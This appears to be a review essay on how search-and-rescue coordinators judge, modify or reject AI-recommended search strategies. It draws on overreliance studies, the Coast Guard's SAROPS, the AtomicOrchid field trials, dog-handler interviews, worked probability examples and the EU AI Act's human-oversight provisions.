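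The way people work may matter as much as what the system shows them. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) studied 77 people doing three tasks with a chatbot whose answers contained plausible false information planted by the researchers. People who used little of the false information tended to read the task carefully at the start, verify the chatbot's answer, and then work more independently, while those who used a lot of it kept going back to the answer. More careful people may both work this way and use less false information, so the study doesn't show that teaching everyone these habits would help.

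### Mistakes that appear after many steps

Most of these experiments asked participants for one-off judgments and gave them all the relevant information. A strategy is harder to check because a mistake in it may become apparent only after the searchers have carried out many steps. The closest evidence, from experiments on plans written by language models, is discouraging.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He and colleagues found that few people's trust matched the quality of the plan when it was flawed, but the match was much better when the plan was good. This would be expected if people trusted nearly every plan. Letting people help plan did not significantly improve the match.

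*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, asked people to judge whether plans were correct. When the language model refined a plan, people seemed to trust it more but did not get better at judging it. The same model wrote both versions, so the second was not guaranteed to be better. A coordinator who asks for a change and gets a new strategy may likewise feel reassured because the system responded, whether or not it fixed the problem.

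In the search for the hiker, a late mistake could arise if the planner sent both drones and the walkers to the valley first, intending to use the drones on the ridge afterwards. By five o'clock the drones would have flat batteries and need two hours to recharge. It would be too dark by then for the walkers to go up the ridge, so nobody would search it until seven. Each goal, constraint and step is sensible on its own, but the steps fit together badly.

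An explanation that cites the phone record would be true and would do nothing to reveal the gap. The coordinator has at least three ways to look for it. With the same assumptions as before (one strategy in five is bad and wastes 60 minutes), and some invented figures for each check, they compare as follows:

| Check | Time taken | Bad strategies caught | Time saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the goals and constraints | 2 minutes | 10% | 1.2 minutes |
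| Work through the whole plan | 15 minutes | 90% | 10.8 minutes |
| Look at an hour-by-hour timeline | 3 minutes | 70% | 8.4 minutes |

Only the timeline saves more time than it takes. On these figures, checking the strategy without it would delay the search more than it helped, so a coordinator could reasonably accept the strategy unchecked. If she had the timeline, she would see that the ridge's row is empty between five and seven and could ask why.

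A timeline is built from the planner's model, so it will not show the gap if the model wrongly assumes that the batteries will last until eight. It also cannot show whether the hiker is really in the valley. To catch these mistakes, she needs to see the assumptions behind the plan, preferably with the doubtful ones marked.

This applies the results on mazes and reviews to strategies, and nobody has shown that they hold there. People will probably check a strategy more if checking is easier, but the percentages from experiments on meals or incomes cannot be used to estimate how many bad strategies they would then reject.

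### An experiment with planted flaws

None of these experiments measured how often people refused good and bad strategies when they were free to refuse either. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could write 20 strategies for simulated searches, run each one many times to measure its success rate, and then plant flaws in some of them. Some flaws should be visible in the list of goals and constraints, some should appear only late in the plan, and some should come from outdated evidence.

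Trained search volunteers would first briefly say what they would do. The researchers would simulate both that plan and the recommended strategy to see which was better. Stating a plan might itself make people think harder, so another group should skip this step. Depending on their group, the volunteers would then see each recommended strategy alone, with a reason, or with a timeline, and accept, reject or modify it.

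The main result would be how often each group rejected strategies that were worse than the volunteer's own plan, and how often it rejected strategies that were better. A timeline that raised the rejection rate for worse strategies from 40% to 60% and left the rate for better ones at 20% would be protecting people from bad strategies, while one that raised both rates by 20 percentage points would only be making them suspicious. The researchers should also record how long each decision took and whether modifications removed the flaw, since a volunteer who fixes a bad strategy has done better than one who rejects it.

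Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% would take roughly 100 independent judgments of bad strategies in each group. If half of the 20 strategies were bad, ten volunteers per group would provide 100 judgments, but more volunteers would be needed because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. People who see a bad strategy every few minutes will also learn to look for them, whereas a coordinator whose system is usually right may have stopped looking. At least one version of the experiment should therefore make only two of the 20 strategies bad, even though it would need about five times as many volunteers.

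## Whether accepting, rejecting and modifying work in search and rescue

A coordinator can judge a change to a search strategy much better if she can see what it does to the chance of finding the hiker. Search planners have a standard way to calculate this for each area:

probability of success = probability that the target is in the area × probability of detecting it there

They then add up the results for all the areas. Because both factors matter, a team that has already searched the valley may gain little by searching it again, even if the hiker is probably there.

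### What a modification costs

Suppose the valley and the ridge are the same size, and the hiker is in the valley with probability 0.6 and on the ridge with probability 0.4. The coordinator has two units of effort to divide between them. One unit covers one area exactly once if no searchers' paths overlap. In practice paths overlap, so search planners often assume that x units of effort in an area will find a hiker who is there with probability 1 − e^(−x), which is 63% for one unit and 86% for two.

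If the valley gets x units and the ridge gets the other 2 − x, the chance of finding the hiker is:

0.6(1 − e^(−x)) + 0.4(1 − e^(−(2 − x)))

This is highest when a little more effort would help equally in either area, so that 0.6e^(−x) = 0.4e^(−(2 − x)). The solution is x = 1 + ½ ln 1.5, or about 1.2.

| Effort in the valley | Effort on the ridge | Chance of finding the hiker |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.519 |
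| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.640 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.632 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.610 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.346 |

If the coordinator divides her people evenly instead of using the best split, which the system recommends, she loses less than one percentage point. She might have a good reason to, such as keeping two experienced teams together. But if she sends everyone to the valley because the hiker is probably there, she loses 12 points. Both changes look reasonable in a list of weighted goals, and only the last column shows how much their losses differ.

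The simple planner in the original example sent everyone to the valley because it added up invented scores for thoroughness. Here, a second unit of effort in the valley adds 0.14 to the chance of success, compared with 0.25 for a first unit on the ridge.

The effect of changing the recommendation also depends on the evidence, so an edit that would be a serious mistake at noon can be the right decision an hour later. The walker's report of seeing the hiker on the ridge is six times as likely if he is there, so it raises the probability for the ridge from 0.4 to 0.8. The best split is now about 0.3 units of effort in the valley and 1.7 on the ridge, which gives a 0.706 chance of success, compared with 0.580 for the original recommendation. Before the report, moving that much effort to the ridge would have reduced the chance to about 0.48.

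### How the Coast Guard plans a search

The US Coast Guard has used computers to plan searches since 1974. Its current program, the Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System (SAROPS), went into operation in January 2007. *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System* (Kratzke, Stone and Frost, 2019) explains how SAROPS recommends where ships and aircraft should look for people lost at sea.

The user first describes one or more scenarios, or possible accounts of what happened. For example, a boat might have sunk at its last known position or run into trouble somewhere along a planned voyage. The user gives each scenario a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For each scenario, the program simulates between 2,500 and 10,000 possible paths, using data on winds and currents to work out how the missing object would have drifted. The user can also mark hazards, which are places and times where trouble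 was more likely.

The type of object also affects the search, because wind pushes a life raft much more than it pushes a swimmer, and searchers can spot a raft more easily. Suppose the target is in the search area and is equally likely to be a raft or a swimmer, and a search would find a raft 90% of the time but a swimmer only 30%. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the target is a raft falls from 50% to 12.5%, because the searchers would probably have seen a raft. SAROPS makes this kind of update for every simulated path after each unsuccessful search.

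Next, the program assigns each available ship and aircraft a rectangle to search in evenly spaced parallel lines. It keeps rectangles for the same type of craft from overlapping. Starting from the most likely places, it moves and reshapes the rectangles to raise the chance of success. When small changes no longer help, it moves one rectangle somewhere else and tries again. It stops when its time runs out or the user interrupts it, then recommends the best plan it has found and estimates that plan's chance of success. Another plan could be better, since the program cannot try them all.

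Before the program makes a recommendation, the user can change the scenarios, their weights, the likely types of object, the hazards and the list of ships and aircraft. According to the U.S. Coast Guard information sheet *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System (SAROPS)*, the user can also enter winds and currents by hand. Most of these changes correct the information the program uses. A coordinator who believes a new witness can raise the weight of one scenario and let the program work out the consequences, instead of guessing how far to move a search rectangle.

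A map of probabilities with recommended search lines resembles Tabrez and colleagues' combined display, but it does not show how much each scenario contributed to a particular rectangle. A coordinator could find out by setting one scenario's weight to zero and running the program again. Kratzke and colleagues do not describe the interface in detail, so it is unclear how easily a coordinator can adjust a recommended rectangle and compare the result.

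SAROPS maximises the chance of success for the next round of searching. *Decision Support for Planning Maritime Search and Rescue* (2019) describes a prototype, Search Planner, that can offer either an optimal plan or a good-enough one. The hiker calculation shows why that might be useful. If several plans are within a point of the best one, a coordinator can choose among them for reasons the program does not take into account, with little loss in the chance of success.

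Coast Guard staff use SAROPS in real rescues. In *An Overboard Long Island Lobsterman*, Metron, which developed the program's main components, credits it with leading rescuers to a fisherman who had spent almost 12 hours in the water. A developer's account of one success can't show how the search would have gone with a different plan. Kratzke and colleagues describe the program's mathematics but do not report how often coordinators follow, change or reject its recommendations, and the best counts of those decisions come from a game.

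### Negotiating with a planner in the field

*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017) describes two trials of AtomicOrchid, a game about a radioactive leak. Players ran around a university campus with smartphones, trying to carry virtual targets to safety before a virtual cloud reached them. Each target needed two players with particular roles. Fuel, for example, needed a soldier and a transporter. Two coordinators at a headquarters could see the whole cloud, while the players outside could see only the radiation reading at their own position.

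A planning program decided which players should team up, which target they should rescue and where to take it. In the first trial, it sent these instructions directly to the players' phones, and each player could accept or reject them. If a player rejected a task, the program made a new plan that did not assign that task to that player. Dodeja and colleagues' definition does not specify what happens after a rejection.

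Sixteen people, most of them students, took part in the first trial. Over two games, the program sent 51 instructions. Players accepted 24 and rejected 11, and the other 16 got no answer from at least one of the two players. How often players followed an instruction depended heavily on what it would disrupt:

| What the instruction required | How often players followed it |
|---|---|
| A new task for a pair that had just finished one | 91% |
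| A new partner after finishing a task | 50% |
| Interrupting a task | 22% |

Of the 11 rejected instructions, 10 interrupted a task. Players also had difficulty joining someone they could not see. They followed only one of the 17 instructions that paired them with a distant player.

The recordings show why. In one game, the program told a player to leave his partner in the middle of a task, then a few seconds later changed both his target and his new partner. His old partner asked whether "they" knew the pair already had a task. The two argued, and when the player left to find his new teammate, his old partner followed him. In another case, a player hesitated to leave her group, and by the time she reached the partner she was looking for, the program had given that partner a different task.

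The program had chosen new pairs to reduce walking distances, but it did not account for the time people would spend arguing or looking for each other. Fischer and colleagues call this the social cost of changing teams. A planner could account for it by adding a penalty for splitting a pair. In a search for a hiker, two volunteers who know each other's pace and have agreed on a route may be worth keeping together even if another pairing would save ten minutes' walking.

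Rejecting an instruction also affected other players. When one pair refused, the program recalculated the plan for everyone, so players on the other side of the campus could receive new tasks for no apparent reason. The pair that refused could not see this. Fischer and colleagues suggest showing players how a rejection would affect the others, so they can make a more informed decision.

Headquarters had little influence in this trial because the coordinators could intervene only by sending text messages. Players carried out 5 of the 16 task instructions headquarters sent (in one place, the paper gives the number of such instructions as six). The coordinators said afterwards that they felt they were supporting the program rather than controlling it.

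### A headquarters that could correct the plan

For the second trial, the researchers gave headquarters the final decision. A coordinator asked the program for a plan, then approved or edited it before anything went to the players. She could drag people and targets into different combinations, or tick a box to keep an existing assignment while the program planned the rest. Players could still press a reject button, but now only to ask headquarters to change the assignment.

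Across two games, the program proposed 45 assignments. Headquarters approved 34 without editing and changed the other 11. It also created 5 assignments by hand, and sent out 39 in total. Players accepted 30 of these, rejected one and did not fully respond to 8. While players were carrying out their tasks, headquarters cancelled 5 assignments and replaced another 5.

Three episodes show how differently these decisions could turn out. In the first, the coordinators noticed that a pair was about to deliver a target and agreed that the pair should collect target 36 next. The program then proposed the same target, and they approved the plan at once. They had a basis for doing so because they had already worked out their own answer.

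In another episode, the program proposed a new task for two players who were already busy. One of them had forgotten to press "accept", so the program treated both as free. The coordinator saw them moving towards their target and understood what had gone wrong. He corrected the mistake by ticking the box to keep their assignment and asking for a new plan, and the players never knew there had been a problem.

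In the third episode, a coordinator called four proposed assignments "stupid" at the start of a game and replaced three of the targets with ones close to the radioactive cloud. He wanted to rescue the most distant targets first. Headquarters later had to cancel two of his assignments, two players "died" in the cloud, and players completed only one of the three changed tasks. The program had a model of how the cloud would spread, but it did not show him what the model predicted for his changes. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the program could comment on a coordinator's changes or simulate their likely results before the coordinator confirms them.

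Sometimes the coordinators instead approved a plan quickly without discussing it, and players had to change teams unnecessarily. We therefore can't tell from the 34 unedited approvals how many plans were good, because the coordinators checked some of those plans but may not have checked others.

| | Planner instructs players directly | Headquarters approves first |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions players accepted | 24 of 51 (47%) | 30 of 39 (77%) |
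| Instructions players completed | 21 of 51 (42%) | 28 of 39 (72%) |
| Targets rescued | 23 of 32 (72%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

Fischer and colleagues emphasise the first two rows, where both differences were statistically significant, and conclude that keeping a person in the loop improved performance. But the share of targets that players rescued hardly changed. In the first trial, players often rescued targets without formally accepting the instruction, and twice without receiving one.

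The percentages in the first two rows also have different bases. The 39 instructions in the second trial exclude proposals that headquarters discarded, so bad proposals lowered the score in the first trial but were often not counted in the second. The researchers had also improved the phone app between trials, for example by showing each task on a map. Their statistical tests treated every instruction as independent, although each trial consisted of two games and many instructions went to the same players. The researchers acknowledge that the interfaces and groups differed, and present the comparison as a supplement to their observations.

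*Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response*, a related paper by Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues from the same project, compared teams that used the planner with teams in which only people allocated tasks. Teams that could request tasks from the planner on demand completed more tasks and worked more efficiently, and their human commanders moved into a supervisory role. The paper warns that this flexibility could harm performance if nobody keeps it in check.

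These players ran outdoors, under time pressure and with incomplete information, which is closer to a rescue than answering questions on a screen. But nobody's life was at stake, and most players in the first trial were students who had trained for less than an hour. Professional rescuers might have stronger habits of following orders, or better reasons for ignoring them. The planner also allocated individual tasks rather than recommending strategies. The closest thing to a strategy was the coordinator's decision at headquarters to rescue the far targets first, which the program could not discuss with him.

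### Guidance from a language model

A language model can give advice in ordinary words, which suits someone who has no time to read a list of weights. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) tracked people's eyes to find out how they use such advice. Thirteen people from a university played a computer game in which they moved through rooms on a grid, unlocked doors, avoided fire and rescued victims whose health was declining. Each person played three rounds of up to 15 minutes, two with a language model and one without.

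Players could press a key to get advice over a simulated radio. The model recommended one immediate objective, usually the nearest victim the player could reach in time, and described which way to go. The researchers gave the model a table of what the player could reach and how far away each item was, because its advice was less reliable when they described the scene in prose or drew it with symbols.

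With the model's help, players rescued significantly more victims per step and earned significantly higher scores, but they did not rescue significantly more victims in total. The higher scores may have come partly from avoiding mistakes, since players lost points for picking up a decoy or a victim who had already died.

But when a player asked for help, the game also revealed the victims' health for five seconds. In the round without the model, players had to infer this from clues such as how close a victim was to a fire. A button that only showed the victims' health might have produced some or all of the benefit.

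The researchers also used a program to divide players into "experts" and "novices" according to how well they had tracked moving objects and found a target shape in two short tests. The labels don't refer to experience of rescue work. Each group was very small because the study had so few players.

Both groups looked less at the game and more at the chat when they had the model. Attention to the game fell less among experts (0.07 on the researchers' scale) than among novices (0.18). Experts' eyes also moved around more when they had the model. Oveisi and Manjunatha suggest that experts kept checking the advice against what they could see, while novices relied on it more passively.

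That is plausible, but eye movements show only where someone looked, and a player might study the map to follow the advice rather than to check it. The experiment also included no wrong advice, so it could not show whether the experts would have rejected it. The researchers plan to test this next. If they also include trained rescuers, they could find out whether rescuers check advice more effectively than people who are only good at spotting shapes.

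*Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* examines AI advisers for teams of people on a simulated mission to rescue victims in a city. According to the paper, such advisers have sometimes improved performance, but the ways they advise and motivate people have also had some bad effects. Like Barr and colleagues' drone adviser, these systems help during a mission, so they offer less evidence about whether someone can judge a whole strategy before the mission starts.

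### What rescuers ask for

Search and rescue staff may want other kinds of help from AI more than they want strategy recommendations. Haque, Lapadula and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center*, held workshops at a command centre in Boston with watchstanders, the staff who answer distress calls and coordinate the response. The watchstanders suggested many uses for AI, including proposing courses of action and recommending which boats or aircraft to launch, but when they voted, the most popular category was automating data entry.

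That makes sense given how staff spend their time. They have to enter the same details into several systems and write a long record of each case, and they find this work tedious. A mistake in a vessel's name is also much easier to spot than a mistake in a search strategy.

The researchers made mock-ups of a program that listens to a distress call, fills in a form and suggests what to ask next. Each suggested answer is linked to the part of the call it came from. In the example, the program has underlined "no, ours" as a doubtful transcription of the boat's name, *No Oars*. Watchstanders liked being able to check an answer directly against its source. They also wanted to remove the running transcript during a call, because it could distract or bias them.

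A strategy recommender could link its reasons to evidence in the same way, so the coordinator could open the phone record and see the time of the last connection. The watchstanders' enthusiasm is weak evidence that this would work, because they saw mock-ups, not a working program. Their worries are still informative. They worried about callers' privacy, using AI when lives were at stake, the time they would spend correcting it, and who would be liable if it failed.

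In *How Can Dog Handlers Help Us Understand the Future of Wilderness Search & Rescue Robots?*, Mott and Williams (2023) interviewed three handlers about how they decide when to trust their search dogs. They studied handlers because a search dog can detect things its handler can't and has no way to explain itself.

The handlers said that people often go wrong by second-guessing a good dog. Handlers learn to trust their dogs through exercises in which neither the handler nor the tester knows where the missing person is hiding, so nobody can give the dog a hint and the handler has to act on the dog's behaviour. They also learn when a dog is less reliable. Hot, dry weather, for instance, makes a scent harder to follow, while cool night air can make it easier.

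Behzad and colleagues' warnings about an AI's weaknesses served the same purpose. A coordinator might learn more about a planner from ten exercises with hidden volunteers than from a demonstration. One handler had seen drone demonstrations create great enthusiasm that disappeared after a few disappointing searches. Mott and Williams recommend showing users how conditions such as smoke or darkness affect a robot, and letting them take control easily when something happens that the robot cannot interpret.

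The interviews also show what can happen when the person with the information and the person with the authority are in different places. At two in the morning, one handler told the operations base he was 98% confident that his dog was following a missing woman up towards a mountain divide. Witnesses had seen her going the other way. The base did not believe him and, citing safety, ordered him back. She had gone up to the divide, and she died before anyone found her.

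Nobody knows whether she would have lived if he had continued, and the danger to the team may have been real. But the episode shows that rejecting a recommendation is not always the cautious choice. The handler also suspected that operations staff would have believed a robot without question. If he is right, they could be too sceptical of a dog and too trusting of a machine, instead of asking, as they should, how often each is right in those conditions.

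These are the recollections of three people in one region, and handlers may remember the times they were right better than the times they were wrong. But unlike the experiments, the recollections come from real searches, where a team may include strangers, volunteers who have paid for their own petrol, and an officer who has never worked with a dog.

### Little time and a weak signal

The calculation for the hiker gives a rough guide to how long the coordinator should spend checking a strategy. Suppose the two units of effort represent eight hours of searching before dark. A 20-minute delay then uses up a twenty-fourth of the effort. With the best split, this lowers the chance of finding the hiker from 0.640 to 0.624, and the loss is greater if his condition is getting worse.

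Changing an even split to the best one gains only 0.8 points, which is not worth 20 minutes of discussion, whereas correcting a recommendation to send everyone to the valley gains 12. The coordinator should therefore look for large mistakes first and leave small ones alone. A system can help by showing how much she would lose by choosing each of a few simple alternatives.

People can also fail to disagree with an AI because they have too little time. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 studies, including an experiment in which people disagreed with an AI's wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The experimenters then proposed giving people more time when the AI was less confident. A search system could similarly give people less time to review a recommendation backed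 by strong evidence and more time to review one based on a single old phone record, although this would fail if the system was confident and wrong.

The same review describes a language model that can produce several disaster response plans within seconds. This saves writing time, but a coordinator still has to read and compare the plans.

Poor communications create a different problem, because the planner may not have an accurate record of what people have done. Suppose the coordinator sends out the best split, with 1.2 units of effort in the valley and 0.8 on the ridge, and nobody finds the hiker. If both teams finished, he is now equally likely to be in either area. But if a storm stopped the ridge team before it started, and its radio is out of range, the chance that he is on the ridge is 69%, while the planner's estimate is still 50%. The planner would recommend dividing the next day's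 effort evenly, and its explanation would be logically correct but based on the false assumption that the ridge had been searched.

Forgetting to press "accept" in AtomicOrchid caused the same kind of mistake. In that game, the coordinator could see the players moving on a map and correct the mistake. In a mountain search, the coordinator might not be able to see the teams, so a system should show which reports a plan depends on and how old they are. It should also treat silence from a team as missing information, not as a sign that the task is finished.

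A strategy can still guide people when the radio fails. If the ridge team knows that nobody may stay on the ridge after dark and that a second day of searching is likely, it can decide when to turn back. But the strategy has to be clear to both the team and the coordinator, and it has to reach the team before the radio fails.

The dog handlers also found it hard to explain why their dogs were reliable, because they had to keep messages short on a shared radio channel. An explanation that needs a map and a table would not fit in such messages either. Search teams already work around some of these limits. *Flying SD Cards, Aerial Repeaters, & Homebrew Apps*, by LaLone, Van Natta and colleagues, documents improvised methods, including airborne radio relays and home-made apps. A recommender that needs a constant connection to a data centre would be a poor fit for such teams.

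Some researchers want robots to infer what the operator is trying to do, so that they need fewer messages. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator with one drone and one ground robot that records an operator's decisions at several levels, from steering around debris to putting a survivor's safety first. The simulator is meant to let the robots infer the operator's goals from these decisions and offer suitable help. The paper demonstrates it on an example mission but reports no results from users.

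### Who answers for the decision

A coordinator who approves a strategy usually becomes responsible for it. The U.S. Coast Guard made this explicit in an earlier edition of its search-and-rescue manual, which introduced SAROPS as the primary planning tool. That edition defined the mission coordinator more clearly as a particular individual and stated that the manual was not meant to unduly restrict sound judgement. The Coast Guard announced an updated edition in February 2026 (*ALCOAST 037/26*).

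Naming one person prevents everyone from assuming that somebody else has checked the plan, but it also gives her a reason to worry about how her decision will look afterwards. If the hiker dies after she follows the program, she can point to its recommendation, but if he dies after she overrules it, she has to defend her own judgement. She might therefore accept a strategy she believes is wrong. The watchstanders' concern about liability suggests that this pressure is real, although Haque and colleagues did not measure whether it changes decisions.

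A good record would make it safer for the coordinator to disagree with a recommendation. It could store the recommended strategy, the evidence available at the time, what she changed and a one-sentence reason. Reviewers could then judge her decision by what she knew, not by where the hiker turned out to be. But a system that requires a written reason for every rejection and none for an acceptance would push her towards accepting, so it should either require reasons for both or not require them at all.

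She also needs real authority. In the area where Mott and Williams interviewed handlers, the county sheriff is in charge of a search and can delegate it to the rescue team or keep control. One handler said this depended partly on the ego of the person in charge. In AtomicOrchid, moving the final decision from the players to headquarters settled who had authority, but it also meant that the players, who would have to walk into the cloud, could no longer refuse. In a real search, there is a strong case for letting a team refuse a route it considers dangerous, whoever approved the strategy.

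The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) will require some of these systems, those it classes as high-risk, to support human control. Under Article 14, developers must design them so that the people who oversee them can correctly interpret their output, disregard, override or reverse it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. This covers interpreting and rejecting a strategy quite directly, but does not require the strategy to be one that the user likes.

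It is less certain which search tools count as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists systems used to dispatch emergency first response services or to set priorities in dispatching them. A program that recommends which helicopter to launch, or which of two missing people to search for first, seems to fit this description. A program that divides a hillside among volunteers who have already arrived is harder to classify, because "dispatch" might not cover directing people once they are at the scene.

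The Act also exempts some systems on the list that do not materially influence a decision, such as those that only do preparatory work. A tool that fills in a form after a call might qualify. A developer would find it harder to claim the exemption for a planner like the one in the second AtomicOrchid trial, where coordinators approved the planner's proposals without changes three-quarters of the time.

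These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). For systems listed in Annex III, they now apply from 2 December 2027.
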